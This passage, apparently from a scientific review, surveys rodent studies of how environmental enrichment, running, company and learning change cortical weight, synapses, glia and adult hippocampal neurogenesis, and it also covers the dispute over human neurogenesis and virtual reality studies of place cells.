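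Rosenzweig and Bennett argue that enrichment and formal training set off the same chain of chemical events. Enriched rats make protein faster in the cortex. This might matter because, in the group's experiments, animals given anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production, around the time of training could still form short-term memories but not long-term ones. After stronger training, the experimenters had to block protein production for longer to prevent a lasting memory. In chicks, the density of spines changed after a single lesson in avoiding an unpleasant bead.

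There is now good evidence that enrichment itself changes gene expression. Kurowska, Miozzo and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Transcriptomic Meta-analysis of Environmental Enrichment Reveal Core Molecular Programs*, reanalysed the raw data from 20 rodent studies that had measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. In mice, many more genes became more active than less active. Among synaptic genes, 188 became more active and 120 became less active. Genes that neurons switch on when they fire were heavily over-represented among the genes that became more active, as we would expect if enrichment works by making neurons fire more.

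The changes were moderate, though. When Kurowska and colleagues plotted the overall gene activity of each mouse, the enriched animals did not form a separate cluster. The rat results hardly overlapped with the mouse results, perhaps because there were few rat datasets and most came from models of addiction or disease. The gene for PSD-95, a synaptic protein, was among those that became more active in the mice, but this does not by itself mean that they had more synapses, because their cells might have been replacing the protein faster.

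Chemicals that regulate arousal may affect whether housing changes the brain at all. Greenough and colleagues cite several reports that drugs interfering with norepinephrine, which the brain releases in states of alertness, reduced or prevented the effects of complex housing on the brain. Housing can also alter such chemical systems. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues write that gerbils from a semi-natural enclosure had 56% more dopamine-carrying fibres in the prefrontal cortex than gerbils housed alone.

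### Watching synapses change

An enriched rat may have more spines than its brother because it formed more or because it lost fewer, and a Golgi count cannot show which. Both are plausible in newly weaned rats, which are approaching the age when spines disappear faster than they form.

Researchers can now photograph the same stretch of dendrite repeatedly through a small window in the skull of a living mouse. *Environmental enrichment enhances patterning and remodeling of synaptic nanoarchitecture* (2022) reports that, in earlier imaging, enrichment led to new spines forming and also affected the elimination of old ones. The 2022 study used a microscope fine enough to follow the shape of individual spine heads and the arrangement of PSD-95 within them, and found that enrichment also altered the remodelling of synapses that stayed in place. Counting only the spines gained and lost would therefore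 miss some of enrichment's effects.

Synapses also replace their proteins. In *DELTA* (2025), researchers injected mice with a dye that bound to all the tagged PSD-95 in the brain. Fourteen days later, they injected a second dye that marked the copies made since, and used the proportions of the two to calculate the protein's average lifetime. In standard cages, it ranged from 10.9 to 17.8 days, depending on the brain region. In mice that had spent the two weeks in an enriched cage, it was about 19% shorter across the brain. Each group had only four mice, so the exact percentage might not replicate, but faster replacement would help explain how enrichment could raise the activity of the PSD-95 gene without adding synapses.

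A synapse can outlast its parts. One that persists for months replaces its PSD-95 protein many times, and its strength or composition can shift with each replacement. Woods and colleagues found that the synapse subtypes' responses to experience were related to how fast they renewed this protein.

### Glia, blood vessels and nets

Enrichment also changes brain tissue other than neurons. Bengoetxea and colleagues report that it increases the size and density of astrocytes, a type of glial cell. The cells that make the fatty sheathing around axons also become more numerous, as do blood vessels. Greenough and colleagues also report larger neuronal cell bodies. There is therefore some evidence for every cause the Berkeley group originally proposed for the heavier cortex, but it is less clear how much each contributes to the cortex's thickness.

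Experiments on rats raised in the dark suggest that the energy needs of extra synapses don't fully explain the growth of extra blood vessels. Darkness leaves the visual cortex with fewer vessels and astrocytes than normal. Bengoetxea and colleagues found that an enriched cage without a running wheel did not make up for either loss. When they added a wheel, astrocyte density rose above that of rats raised in normal light, even though the animals were still in the dark.

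Enrichment also affects perineuronal nets, meshes of protein and sugar that form around some neurons as the cortex matures. These nets limit the sprouting of axons and help to end the early critical period that Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual system. The nets develop abnormally in rats raised in the dark, but an enriched cage largely prevented this. Enrichment helped the cortex of these rats settle into its adult form, so it does not always make a brain more changeable.

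### Learning or exercise?

Enriched rats learn more than caged rats, but they also run and climb more. Their extra synapses might store what they have learned, or they might be a by-product of more active neurons, much as muscles thicken with lifting. *Learning causes synaptogenesis, whereas motor activity causes angiogenesis, in cerebellar cortex* (Black, Isaacs and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of learning from those of activity.

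Researchers gave some adult rats difficult acrobatic training and others extensive exercise, while a third group stayed inactive. They then examined a part of the cerebellum that is active during limb movements in both acrobatics and exercise. If repeated use were enough to create synapses, the exercised rats should have gained them too.

Black and colleagues found more synapses per Purkinje cell, the main output neuron of the cerebellar cortex, in rats trained in acrobatics than in exercised or inactive rats. The exercised rats had no more synapses per cell than the inactive rats, but they had denser blood vessels than both other groups. So synapses and vessels can increase separately, and in this part of the brain synapses increased with the learning of a skill, not with the amount of movement.

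Two follow-up studies support the split between the effects of learning and exercise. Isaacs, Anderson and colleagues (1992), in *Exercise and the brain*, kept adult female rats on a similar programme for a month. Both treadmill running and free access to a wheel shortened the distance from blood vessels to the surrounding tissue. In enriched rats, glia increase along with both synapses and vessels, so it had been harder to tell which change they were linked to. Anderson, Li and colleagues (1994), in *Glial hypertrophy is associated with synaptogenesis following motor‐skill learning*, found that glial growth accompanied the new synapses from skill learning but not the new vessels from exercise.

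Besides involving more learning than running, acrobatic training may be more stressful or demand more attention, and either might affect synapses through hormones. Greenough and his colleague Fen-Lei Chang had already tested for that kind of explanation in the visual cortex. They cut the connection between the two hemispheres in rats and covered one eye with an opaque contact lens during maze training. Since most fibres from a rat's eye cross to the other side of the brain, what the animal saw in the maze reached mainly one hemisphere, whereas hormones would have reached both. The neurons opposite the open eye grew more dendritic branches than those on the other side. In a control group, wearing the lens did not by itself produce a difference.

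Maze training also seems to change fewer types of neuron than enriched housing, which presents animals with more kinds of problem. In a 1979 experiment by Greenough's group, about 25 days of training on changing maze problems lengthened the dendrites of two types of neuron in the visual cortex but not those of a third type, which enriched housing had altered in earlier studies.

Greenough and colleagues thought that enriched and caged rats probably differed in accumulated knowledge, though they called the term "rather hazy" and acknowledged that no one had shown what the new synapses represented. The experiments make a good case that learning causes synapses to form, but they leave open whether those synapses hold the memory. A new synapse might instead make later learning easier, or support the skill without storing it. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove the synapses a rat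 had gained by learning an obstacle course, leave the rest alone, and see whether the rat could still cross it.

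## Does housing affect the birth of new neurons?

Housing changes the connections of existing neurons, and it might also change how many new ones the adult hippocampus gains. The new neurons are granule cells, which form in the dentate gyrus, a curved strip of the hippocampus. These small cells pass signals from the neighbouring cortex to the rest of the hippocampus. In *Experience-Induced Neurogenesis in the Senescent Dentate Gyrus*, Kempermann, Kuhn and Gage (1998) estimated that two-month-old mice gain about one new granule cell a day for every 1,700 existing ones.

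In 1964, Joseph Altman and Gopal Das tested whether enrichment affected the birth of brain cells, but found only new glia. A 2022 review, *The role of enriched environment in neural development and repair*, suggests that they missed the new neurons because they focused on the cortex.

### How a granule cell joins the circuit

A new granule cell starts when a stem cell divides at the inner edge of the granule cell layer. The division produces precursors that divide several more times. Their descendants then stop dividing, move a short way into the layer and grow into neurons.

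Llorens-Martín and colleagues give a timetable for the development of new neurons in rodents. The axon starts growing at about 10 days and reaches its targets elsewhere in the hippocampus at 12 or 13 days. The cell's first spines appear only later, at about 16 days, and excitatory synapses appear in the third week. The number of spines levels off at 8 to 10 weeks, when the cell looks and behaves like its older neighbours. New cells develop more slowly in macaques, where they grow their finest dendritic branches only after 11 to 23 weeks.

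Most new cells die before reaching that stage. Housing could therefore raise the number of new neurons by making more cells divide or by keeping more of the new cells alive.

### Counting with BrdU

To tell these apart, researchers inject animals with bromodeoxyuridine (BrdU), a chemical that resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. A cell that is copying its DNA in order to divide builds BrdU into the copy, where it stays. The BrdU remains available for only about two hours after an injection, so it labels the cells that were copying their DNA during that time. The researchers later kill the animal and use an antibody to find the labelled cells in brain slices. A second antibody, which binds to a protein called NeuN, shows which of them have become neurons.

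Killing some animals the day after the last injection gives a measure of division. Killing others four weeks later shows how many labelled cells survived, and

new neurons = labelled cells present after four weeks × share of them that are neurons

Kempermann and his colleagues acknowledge that the method has some built-in errors. A labelled cell that divides again passes BrdU to both daughter cells, which inflates the count, while repeated divisions dilute the label. BrdU may also damage some of the cells it marks. As a check, many laboratories stain for proteins that cells make themselves: Ki-67 in dividing cells and doublecortin in young neurons. These stains need no injection, so they can be used on human tissue.

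### The Salk mice

Gerd Kempermann, Georg Kuhn and Fred Gage of the Salk Institute reported in 1997 that enrichment increased the number of new neurons in adult mice. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Probing the Workings of Hearts and Minds* (1997), the experimenters divided closely related mice between enriched and standard cages at 21 days of age, left them there for 40 days, tested them, and returned them to the same cages for another 23 days. The enriched mice had 57% more surviving labelled cells, although cell division had not increased. They also had 15% more granule cells in total.

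New adult neurons can't easily explain the whole 15% difference. If a dentate gyrus gained one new cell a day for every 1,700 neurons, it would add less than 4% to its neurons in 63 days, and a 57% higher rate would add only about another 2%. Newly weaned mice probably produce granule cells faster than that, and enrichment may also have kept some older cells alive. Part of the difference may come from late development.

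The group's 1998 experiment avoided this problem by starting with 50 female mice, aged 6 or 18 months, that had always lived in standard cages. Half of each age group moved to a large cage with 13 mice, toys, tunnels, treats and a running wheel. After four weeks there, the mice received daily BrdU injections for 12 days. The figures below are averages per dentate gyrus four weeks after the last injection.

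| Measure | 6 months, standard | 6 months, enriched | 18 months, standard | 18 months, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of surviving labelled cells that were neurons | 41% | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| Labelled neurons | 285 | 684 | 32 | 105 |
| All granule cells | 390,000 | 391,000 | 357,000 | 374,000 |

Cell division again did not differ between the cages. Among the younger mice, 68% more labelled cells survived in the enriched group and a larger share of them were neurons, so the enriched mice had 2.4 times as many new neurons. But the extra 400 or so neurons amount to about 0.1% of the granule cells, too few to change the total measurably. The differences in the bottom row are not statistically significant.

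*Effects of Long-Term Environmental Enrichment on Anxiety, Memory, Hippocampal Plasticity* reports that after prolonged enrichment, mice had 15% more neurons in the dentate gyrus than controls, but at 12 months they had no more young neurons. Enrichment may have added or saved neurons early on, and the extra neurons may have survived after its effect on new cells faded.

### More births or fewer deaths?

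In 1999 Henriette van Praag, with Kempermann and Gage, tested which part of the enriched cage mattered. They compared mice that learned a water maze, mice that swam for the same time without learning anything, mice with a running wheel, enriched mice and controls. Neither maze training nor swimming changed the number of labelled cells. Running doubled the number of labelled cells that survived, about the same increase as enrichment produced, and also increased cell division. Since the group's enriched cages had contained a wheel, the wheel might explain their earlier results.

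Although that experiment found no effect of learning, Elizabeth Gould's laboratory reported in the same year that training rats on tasks that depend on the hippocampus kept more of their new cells alive. The age of the labelled cells during training may matter, since training might save only cells at a sensitive stage.

Enrichment also seems to have such a window. *Role of NMDA Receptors in Adult Neurogenesis and Normal Development* cites evidence that a week of enrichment affects a new cell's survival most when it comes in the second week after the cell's birth. The researchers therefore labelled cells, gave the mice an enriched cage only from day 7 to day 14, and counted the labelled cells on day 28. More had survived in the enriched mice. Enrichment had a similar effect in mice whose dentate gyrus lacked working NMDA receptors, although fewer of their new cells survived overall. Enrichment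 can therefore protect new neurons even without the receptor that starts many changes at existing synapses. The enriched cage contained a wheel, so the week of enrichment included running.

Many reviews conclude that running produces more new cells and enrichment keeps more of them alive. If so, running followed by enrichment should increase the number of new neurons more than either treatment alone. Fabel and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Additive Effects of Physical Exercise and Environmental Enrichment on Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis* by giving mice 10 days of running and then 35 days of enrichment. The increase in new neurons was about 30% greater than with either treatment alone.

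However, enrichment can also increase cell division. Kempermann, Brandon and Gage (1998), in *Environmental stimulation of 129/SvJ mice causes increased cell proliferation and neurogenesis*, used a strain that normally makes few new neurons. Enrichment doubled the number of dividing cells in these mice and gave them 67% more new neurons. The stage at which enrichment acts therefore depends partly on the animal's genes.

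### Enrichment without running

If enrichment itself protects new cells, a cage with toys and companions but no running wheel should still increase neurogenesis. Laboratories disagree about whether it does.

Mustroph (2012) describes an experiment by Kobilo and colleagues with four kinds of cage: empty, toys only, wheel only, or both. Mice with a wheel had more new neurons, and toys made no difference with or without the wheel. Mustroph objected that the mice might have grown used to the toys, which the experimenters rearranged every week but never replaced. Even so, Mustroph's own work pointed to exercise as the critical variable.

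Grégoire, Bonenfant and colleagues (2014), in *Untangling the Influences of Voluntary Running, Environmental Complexity, Social Housing and Stress*, used a more careful control. They moved male mice between two cages six times a week for four weeks. A running group alternated between a cage with a running disc and one with an identical-looking disc that was locked. Another group alternated between the locked-disc cage and a complex cage with two companions and tunnels that the experimenters kept rearranging.

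Running raised all four markers measured, from dividing cells to surviving ones. The complex cage raised none of them and added nothing to the effect of running, but mice housed in it had two to three times as many granule cells with signs of recent activity, and less of the stress hormone corticosterone. Mice with constant access to the disc ran about twice as far as those with access on alternate days (330 km against 154 km) but had no more new neurons, so the benefit of running seems to level off.

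Grégoire and colleagues could have missed a modest effect because they had only six mice per group and the mice spent half their time outside the complex cage. But running had a clear effect on the same schedule, so any effect of tunnels and cage mates in these adult males must have been considerably smaller than that of running.

By contrast, *Enlarged housing space and increased spatial complexity enhance hippocampal neurogenesis* (Funabashi, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher measure of young neurons in mice kept in a large cage full of objects, with no increase in cell division. Motion sensors implanted in the mice showed that this housing didn't make them more active after the first day. The results would be good evidence that housing affects the survival of new neurons if the measurement were better. The researchers counted how often the young neurons' dendrites crossed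 a line, so longer dendrites would have raised the count without any extra cells. The four control mice also shared a single cage, so anything peculiar to that cage would look like an effect of housing.

Madroñal, López-Aracil and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Enriched Physical and Social Environments on Motor Performance, Associative Learning*, found a large effect of company. They housed one-month-old mice for a month under four conditions, with ten animals in each, and counted new neurons per brain section:

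| | Alone | Three to a cage |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cage | 9.1 | 25.4 |
| Wheel, tunnel, ladder and nesting material | 29.7 | 39.6 |

Company alone nearly tripled the count. In mice examined at about six months old, after weeks of training, the counts were low and did not differ significantly between conditions. Grégoire and colleagues found only a small increase in one marker when they compared grouped with solitary mice in bare cages, but their mice were two months old at the start. Very young mice may need company more. The low figure for solitary mice may also reflect harm from isolation rather than a benefit from company.

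Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues describe another positive result from Monteiro and colleagues, in which mice with toys and shelters had about 600 new neurons per square millimetre, compared with 400 in controls. The evidence that running increases neurogenesis is much more consistent than the evidence for objects or company. Objects and company probably do increase it under some conditions, particularly in young animals, but nobody has established exactly what those conditions are.

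### Identical mice in one enclosure

All these experiments compare group averages. Kempermann (2019) points out in *Environmental enrichment, new neurons and the neurobiology of individuality* that enrichment researchers have rarely studied differences between animals in the same cage. His laboratory had already studied these differences in an experiment reported in *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice* (Freund et al., 2013).

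The researchers put 40 inbred female mice, as alike genetically as identical twins, into one large enriched enclosure for three months. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and antennas around the enclosure recorded where it went. From these records the researchers calculated its "roaming entropy", a measure of how evenly it covered the territory. In its basic form,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of time the mouse spends at place i. A mouse that divides its time equally among four places scores 2. One that spends 70% of its time at one of them and 10% at each of the others scores about 1.36, even if it moves around just as much.

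The mice became less alike as they grew older, with some ranging widely and others keeping to a few places. Those with higher cumulative roaming entropy tended to have more new neurons. All the mice had the same genes and shared the same enclosure, so neither genes nor the enclosure's contents could explain these differences. Small early differences, social rank or luck may have given each animal a somewhat different life in the same surroundings.

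The correlation may have arisen because exploring kept new neurons alive or because mice with more new neurons explored more. Mice in ordinary cages also differ from one another, so the 2013 comparison couldn't show that the rich enclosure caused the variation. Körholz and colleagues (2018), from the same laboratory, therefore compared 40 enriched mice with 40 in standard housing. Enrichment increased the variation in neurogenesis and exploration but left the variation in most other traits unchanged.

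### Wild rodents

Most of this evidence comes from a few laboratory strains bred in cages for many generations. Hauser and colleagues (2009) caught wild long-tailed wood mice and gave some running wheels. The mice used the wheels, but running had no detectable effect on cell division, young neurons or the survival of new cells. Moving from the wild to a laboratory cage did not change neurogenesis either.

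The second result is more surprising, because neurogenesis should have fallen in newly caged wild mice if barren cages suppressed it in general. The experiment was small and used one species, but it suggests that not all rodents respond to housing as strongly as laboratory mice do.

Results from other wild species are mixed. *Humanised Environmental Enrichment* (2026) describes a study of free-living male meadow voles in which those with larger home ranges had more dividing cells in the dentate gyrus, but not more young neurons. *Age-related changes in dentate gyrus cell numbers, neurogenesis* cites counts showing 30 to 40% more granule cells in old wild bank voles and wood mice than in young ones. Recent studies of ageing laboratory rodents found no such increase. Wild rodents may therefore keep more of the neurons they make than laboratory rodents do, even if a wheel does little to increase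 how many they make.

### The dispute over adult humans

In 1998 a team including Gage examined the brains of cancer patients who had received the label BrdU so that doctors could monitor their tumours. Some granule cells contained BrdU, and the Salk Institute (1998) announced that the adult human hippocampus grows new cells. Spalding and colleagues (2013) dated neurons by the radioactive carbon that nuclear bomb tests had released into the air, and estimated that each hippocampus gains about 700 new neurons a day.

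Sorrells and colleagues (2018) challenged this in *Human Hippocampal Neurogenesis Drops Sharply in Children to Undetectable Levels in Adults*. They stained 59 samples from autopsies and epilepsy surgery for doublecortin and another marker of young neurons. They found many young neurons in infants, only a few in the oldest children, and none in adults.

Within weeks, Boldrini and colleagues (2018) published the opposite conclusion in *Human Hippocampal Neurogenesis Persists throughout Aging*. They examined the brains of 28 people aged 14 to 79 who had died suddenly, and estimated that even the oldest had thousands of young neurons in the dentate gyrus.

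Moreno-Jiménez and colleagues (2019) argued that the way laboratories preserve tissue could explain the conflict. When they left samples in fixative for too long, the doublecortin signal faded. In tissue fixed quickly and briefly, they found thousands of young neurons in 13 healthy people aged 43 to 87, and fewer in people with Alzheimer's disease.

Sceptics reasonably replied that doublecortin may also appear in neurons that are not newly born, and that a continuing supply of new neurons requires dividing precursors, which were very hard to find in adults. Poor preservation alone also doesn't explain why the same methods revealed plenty of young neurons in infants.

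In *Identification of Proliferating Neural Progenitors in the Adult Human Hippocampus*, Dumitru and colleagues (2025) looked for the precursors by measuring gene activity in individual cell nuclei from people of all ages. For the adult samples, they first used Ki-67 to pick out dividing cells. Machine-learning programs identified some of the cells as neural precursors. Some adults had many of these precursors and others had hardly any.

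This addresses the objection about missing precursors more directly than another doublecortin count would. But gene activity shows only that the cells exist, not how many lasting neurons they produce. Some adults probably make new neurons, but the rate is very uncertain, so it is unclear how much an emulation of an adult human brain would lose by leaving them out. Nobody has shown that housing changes the rate in people, because counting the cells requires brain tissue.

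### What the new neurons do

Enriched mice often learn better and have more new neurons, but their brains also change in many other ways. The review *Effects of environmental enrichment and voluntary exercise on neurogenesis, learning and memory* (2011) concludes that the causal link between new neurons and learning remains unclear. The 1998 Salk experiment is weak evidence of better memory, because the enriched mice reached the hidden platform in a water maze sooner but also swam faster, and their routes were no shorter.

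Some animals gain neurons without learning any better. Rhodes (2003) found that exercise greatly increased neurogenesis in mice bred for heavy running but did not improve their spatial learning. Madroñal and colleagues found that living with other mice increased neurogenesis without improving learning, although they measured learning in the older mice, whose neuron counts did not differ between housing conditions.

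A stronger test is to prevent new neurons from forming. Clark, Ryzhenko and colleagues (2008) irradiated the hippocampus of mice before letting them run. Without normal neurogenesis, running no longer improved spatial memory, but it still improved balance and memory of a place where the mice had been shocked. Garthe and colleagues (2016) used a chemotherapy drug that reduces neurogenesis. Enriched mice normally adapted faster when the experimenters moved the platform in a water maze, and the drug removed this advantage. However, Madroñal and colleagues cite an experiment in which enrichment improved spatial learning even without new neurons. Radiation and chemotherapy also have side effects, such as inflammation, that could affect learning on their own.

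Sahay and colleagues (2011) avoided those side effects by adding neurons. They deleted a gene that promotes the death of young neurons, so more of them survived without any change in housing. The mice became better at telling apart two similar boxes, only one of which was where they had been shocked, but did no better on several other tests of learning and mood. Together with Garthe's result, this is fairly good evidence that new neurons help rodents separate similar memories and update old ones, but much weaker evidence that they improve memory in general.

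New neurons may also weaken old memories. Akers and colleagues (2014) taught adult mice to fear a particular box and then gave some of them running wheels for several weeks. The runners gained more new neurons and remembered the box less well, perhaps because the new cells' connections disrupted the circuit that had stored the memory. If so, an enriched mouse may be quick to learn a platform's new position partly because it remembers the old one less well.

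## Which features of an enriched environment change the brain?

A running wheel alone can raise the number of new neurons in the hippocampus, but exercise doesn't explain why enriched rats have a heavier cortex. An enriched cage also gives a rat more to see and smell, more company, more handling by staff, and objects to explore. In the 1960s and 1970s the Berkeley group tried to separate these features, mostly by removing one or supplying it alone, then weighing the brains. For comparison, ordinary enrichment usually made the cortex about 5% heavier than that of isolated rats.

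### Sight and smell

The visual cortex responds strongly to enrichment, so sight was the obvious factor to test. Krech, Rosenzweig and Bennett (1962), in *Effects of Complex Environment and Blindness on Rat Brain*, removed the eyes of some rats under anaesthetic on the day of weaning. Some of the blinded rats then lived in the enriched cage with sighted littermates, and others lived alone. After about 80 days, enrichment had increased the weight of the cortex, including the visual cortex, in blind rats much as it did in sighted ones. Blindness itself reduced the weight of most of the brain, but blind rats from the enriched cage still had a heavier cortex than sighted rats from solitary cages.

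The experimenters concluded that the visual cortex takes part in more than vision. Their later results with rats housed in the dark are consistent with this. They also found the usual brain differences in rats that could not smell. So neither sight nor smell is essential for these differences, although a rat that has lost one sense can still explore with the others.

Extra visual stimulation alone also had no effect. Gilbert Ricard, at Berkeley, showed caged rats slides for two hours twice a day for 30 days, and their brains did not differ from those of controls in weight or enzyme activity. Another laboratory had reported that enzyme activity in the visual cortex differed between rats facing a striped wall and rats facing a blank one. The Berkeley group tried to replicate this difference but found none.

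### Company

Other researchers had suggested that living in a group might explain the whole effect. Rosenzweig, Bennett and colleagues (1977) tested this in *Social Grouping Cannot Account for Cerebral or Behavioral Effects of Enriched Environments* by putting 12 rats in every cage and varying only what else the cage contained. One group had the usual objects and another had an empty cage. Two more groups had a clear plastic maze between the food on the cage floor and the water bottle near the top, so the rats had to climb through it to drink. One maze changed daily and the other stayed the same.

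The table gives the difference in cortical weight from littermates living alone, with 34 rats in each condition.

| Twelve rats living with | Whole cortex | Occipital cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Changing objects (EC) | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| A maze that changed daily | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| A maze that stayed the same | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Nothing else | 2.7% | 2.8% |

Company alone produced about half the usual effect on the whole cortex. This was more than Rosenzweig's group had expected, since in 1973 it had argued that company contributed little, if anything. The group suggested that rats living together also learn a good deal, because they come to recognise one another and know each other's habits.

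Group living had less effect on problem-solving. After 90 days, rats housed in a group of 12 without objects made about as many errors in a series of mazes as rats kept three to a cage. Rats housed in a group of 12 with objects made fewer errors.

One of the 1977 results is hard to interpret. When the experimenters put 48 rats into three large cages joined by tunnels, the brains of rats with and without objects matched those of ordinary enriched rats. Objects may matter less in a large crowd, but Rosenzweig and colleagues thought the tunnels were a more likely explanation, because a rat had to climb 20 cm up a wall to enter one and climb down again at the other end. The "empty" cages may therefore have been about as demanding as the simple maze. They acknowledged that a single large cage without tunnels would have been a better test.

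The brains of those 48 rats had not reached a limit. In a separate set of experiments, groups of 12 lived in an outdoor pit nine metres square, with soil, stones, branches and weeds but no toys. Their cortex was 7.4% heavier than that of isolated littermates, compared with 4.2% for littermates in the laboratory's enriched cage. The pit differed from the cage in too many ways to tell which feature helped, but the result shows that the standard enriched cage was a fairly modest treatment.

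### Rats enriched alone

If objects can change the brain without company, a rat that explores them alone should develop a heavier cortex. In 1972 Rosenzweig and Bennett tested this by putting single rats into an enriched cage for two hours a day, which had been enough to change the brains of rats in groups. *Direct Contact with Enriched Environment Is Required to Alter Cerebral Weights* (Ferchmin, Bennett and Rosenzweig, 1973) reports the results. Lone rats developed only slight brain differences unless the experimenters used darkness or a stimulant drug to prime them to explore. Primed rats developed the differences typical of enrichment.

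Rats are more active in the dark, and companions may normally prime each other by increasing activity. But social contact itself seems to matter less than exploring, since methamphetamine increased the effect of enrichment in groups of rats even though it made them interact less. Stimulants might also act on the brain directly, so drug experiments are not ideal evidence. The two hours are also not an established minimum.

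A plastic maze could occupy a lone rat without drugs. *Maze Training Alters Brain Anatomy and Cortical RNA/DNA* (Bennett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 1977) reports 13 experiments in which solitary rats had to cross a maze to get from food to water. The pattern of barriers changed every day. After about 30 days without contact with other rats, their cortex was on average 2.9% heavier than that of isolated littermates. The difference was 4.8% for littermates in the full enriched condition. Each average comes from 76 rats.

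The maze rats learned. When the experimenters timed six of them on the harder patterns, the median crossing time fell from 25 seconds on the first complete trial to 8 seconds by the fourth.

### Handling, stress and movement

The maze rats also climbed more and had more space than rats in small cages. So in five of the experiments, Bennett and colleagues added a control group that lived alone in the same large cages. These rats climbed through the same plastic box to reach water, but the box had no barriers. The experimenters handled every rat daily. The cortex of the rats with the empty box was only 0.7% heavier than that of isolated rats, a difference that could easily be chance. The cortex of the maze rats in the same experiments was 2.9% heavier than that of isolated rats.

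This comparison is one of the most informative in the Berkeley work because the two groups had the same space, handling and need to climb for water, and differed mainly in whether they had to find a way through. The barriers also made the maze rats' route longer, and those rats moved to a different cage each day. But in other experiments, solitary rats that stayed in one cage with one fixed maze still gained 3.5%, so changing cages wasn't necessary for a gain.

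The fixed maze is a problem for the theory that learning drives the growth, since a rat presumably masters a simple maze within days. Bennett and colleagues thought that even a simple pattern challenged the rats enough to change the cortex. The changing maze had a larger effect on the ratio of RNA to DNA in the visual cortex, a rough measure of the cells' capacity to make protein, but the two mazes' effects on cortical weight did not differ significantly.

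Other controls make handling, stress and exercise unlikely explanations. Daily handling did not change brain weight, and neither did deliberate daily stress, although the stress altered the weight of the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. Enrichment had its usual effect even in rats without a pituitary gland, which normally controls the release of those hormones. When Ferchmin and a colleague made rats climb the cage wall and hang upside down to gnaw their food, the exercise had no effect on the weight of the cortex.

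Solitary rats in large, empty cages gained almost nothing. This suggests that companions, rather than extra space, produced the gain in rats housed 12 to an empty cage, which had more of both than isolated rats. In the same five experiments, rats with companions and no objects gained 3.2%, about as much as solitary rats with mazes.

### The observer rats

Ferchmin and colleagues tested whether rats could benefit from an enriched cage that they could only observe. They put three observer rats in each large enriched cage, each alone in a small wire-mesh cage, while twelve other rats ran loose among the usual objects. The mesh had 12 mm openings, so the observers could see, hear and smell everything and touch noses with any rat that came close.

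The experimenters also gave the observers some variety by moving every mesh cage to the next of four enriched cages four times a day. Over the day, an observer's mesh cage hung from the ceiling, hung on the left and right walls, and stood on the floor. Littermates of the observers lived loose in the enriched cage or alone in an isolation room. One experiment started when the rats were about 25 days old and the other when they were about 65 days old, and both lasted 31 days. The combined figures below come from 22 rats in each condition and show the difference from the isolated rats.

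| Brain weight | Observers | Enriched rats |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex | +0.5% | +4.2% |
| Occipital cortex | +1.5% | +5.7% |
| Somesthetic cortex | −2.6% | +2.4% |
| Rest of brain | −0.1% | +0.7% |
| Ratio of cortex to rest of brain | +0.6% | +3.5% |

After a month inside the enriched cage, the observers' brains showed no statistically significant differences from those of the isolated rats. Rats that could move freely in such a cage, however, showed measurable brain changes with only about two hours of access a day.

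The observers responded to their surroundings. When a mesh cage was moved to a new place, the loose rats often swarmed over it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the observers were interacting with another rat, but only 10% were fifteen minutes later. The observers tended to keep sniffing towards a loose rat after it had lost interest in them.

The observers also behaved like isolated rats. In the second experiment, Ferchmin and colleagues put each rat in a box with five compartments for five minutes on two successive days. The enriched rats entered more side compartments than the observers on both days, and the observers explored, if anything, slightly less than the isolated rats.

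The mesh cages had about 40% less floor space than the isolated rats' cages, and the tight confinement may have cancelled a small benefit from the view. Also, 22 rats per group could have been too few to detect an effect of 1 or 2%. Neither problem could plausibly have hidden an effect as large as that of ordinary enrichment.

It is less clear whether rats learn anything by watching. In 1952 Bernard Hymovitch reported that rats from mesh cages inside a large furnished cage later made almost as few maze errors as rats that had lived loose in it. In a similar experiment that year by Donald and Janet Forgays, the mesh-cage rats did clearly worse than the loose ones, though most of the mesh-cage groups still did better than rats raised behind solid walls. Ferchmin and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy, but both results suggest that rats may learn something by watching, even if it doesn't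 make the cortex heavier.

### Rats in virtual reality

The observers could not touch the objects, and their movements had little effect on what they sensed. Researchers can separate these two limitations in virtual reality. A rat stands on a floating ball surrounded by a projected scene. The scene moves as the rat's feet turn the ball, but the rat can't touch anything in it.

Most of these experiments record place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. *Multisensory Control of Hippocampal Spatiotemporal Selectivity* (Ravassard, Kees and colleagues, 2013) compared rats on a real track with rats on a virtual one. On the virtual track, rats could see distant landmarks and feel their legs moving, but smells, textures and the balance organs of the inner ear gave them no useful information about where they were. About 45% of the place cells were active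 on the real track and 20% on the virtual one. The cells that remained active still responded to particular places.

*Impaired spatial selectivity and intact phase precession in two-dimensional virtual reality* (Aghajan, Acharya and Moore, 2015) reports a greater disruption when rats foraged on an open virtual platform. A harness let the rats turn their heads but not their bodies. The cells' peak firing rates were 68% lower than on a real platform in a similar room. Spatial information, which measures how much a cell's firing reveals about the animal's position, fell by 75%, from 1.35 to 0.33 bits. The team recorded 258 cells in both worlds on the same day, and only 109 were active in both, though some of the other 149 may have been quiet in the real room as well.

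Mayank Mehta, the study's senior author, told PsyPost that the hippocampal activity was "completely different" in the two worlds. Missing bodily signals were only part of the reason. In another version of the task, the experimenters marked rewards with virtual pillars at fixed positions, so the rats ran the same routes repeatedly. Spatial information rose to 1.11 bits, although the harness still prevented the rats from turning their bodies. Aghajan and colleagues thought the cells could respond to places again because, on a repeated route, the same steps always go with the same view.

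The number may overstate the recovery. Many cells fired at the same distance along several different routes, as if they were tracking how far the rat had run. On a fixed route, such cells would also appear to track place.

Other laboratories restored some of the missing signals. Aronov and Tank (2014), in *Engagement of neural circuits underlying 2D spatial navigation*, built a virtual reality system that let rats turn their whole bodies and walk in any direction. Place cells then mapped an open virtual area much as they map a real one. Chen, King and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice*, obtained similar patterns by letting mice rotate their heads horizontally, although each place cell responded to a somewhat wider area than in a real arena. Turning seems to matter a great deal, perhaps because a rat receives contradictory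 information when it sees the room rotate but its inner ear detects no rotation.

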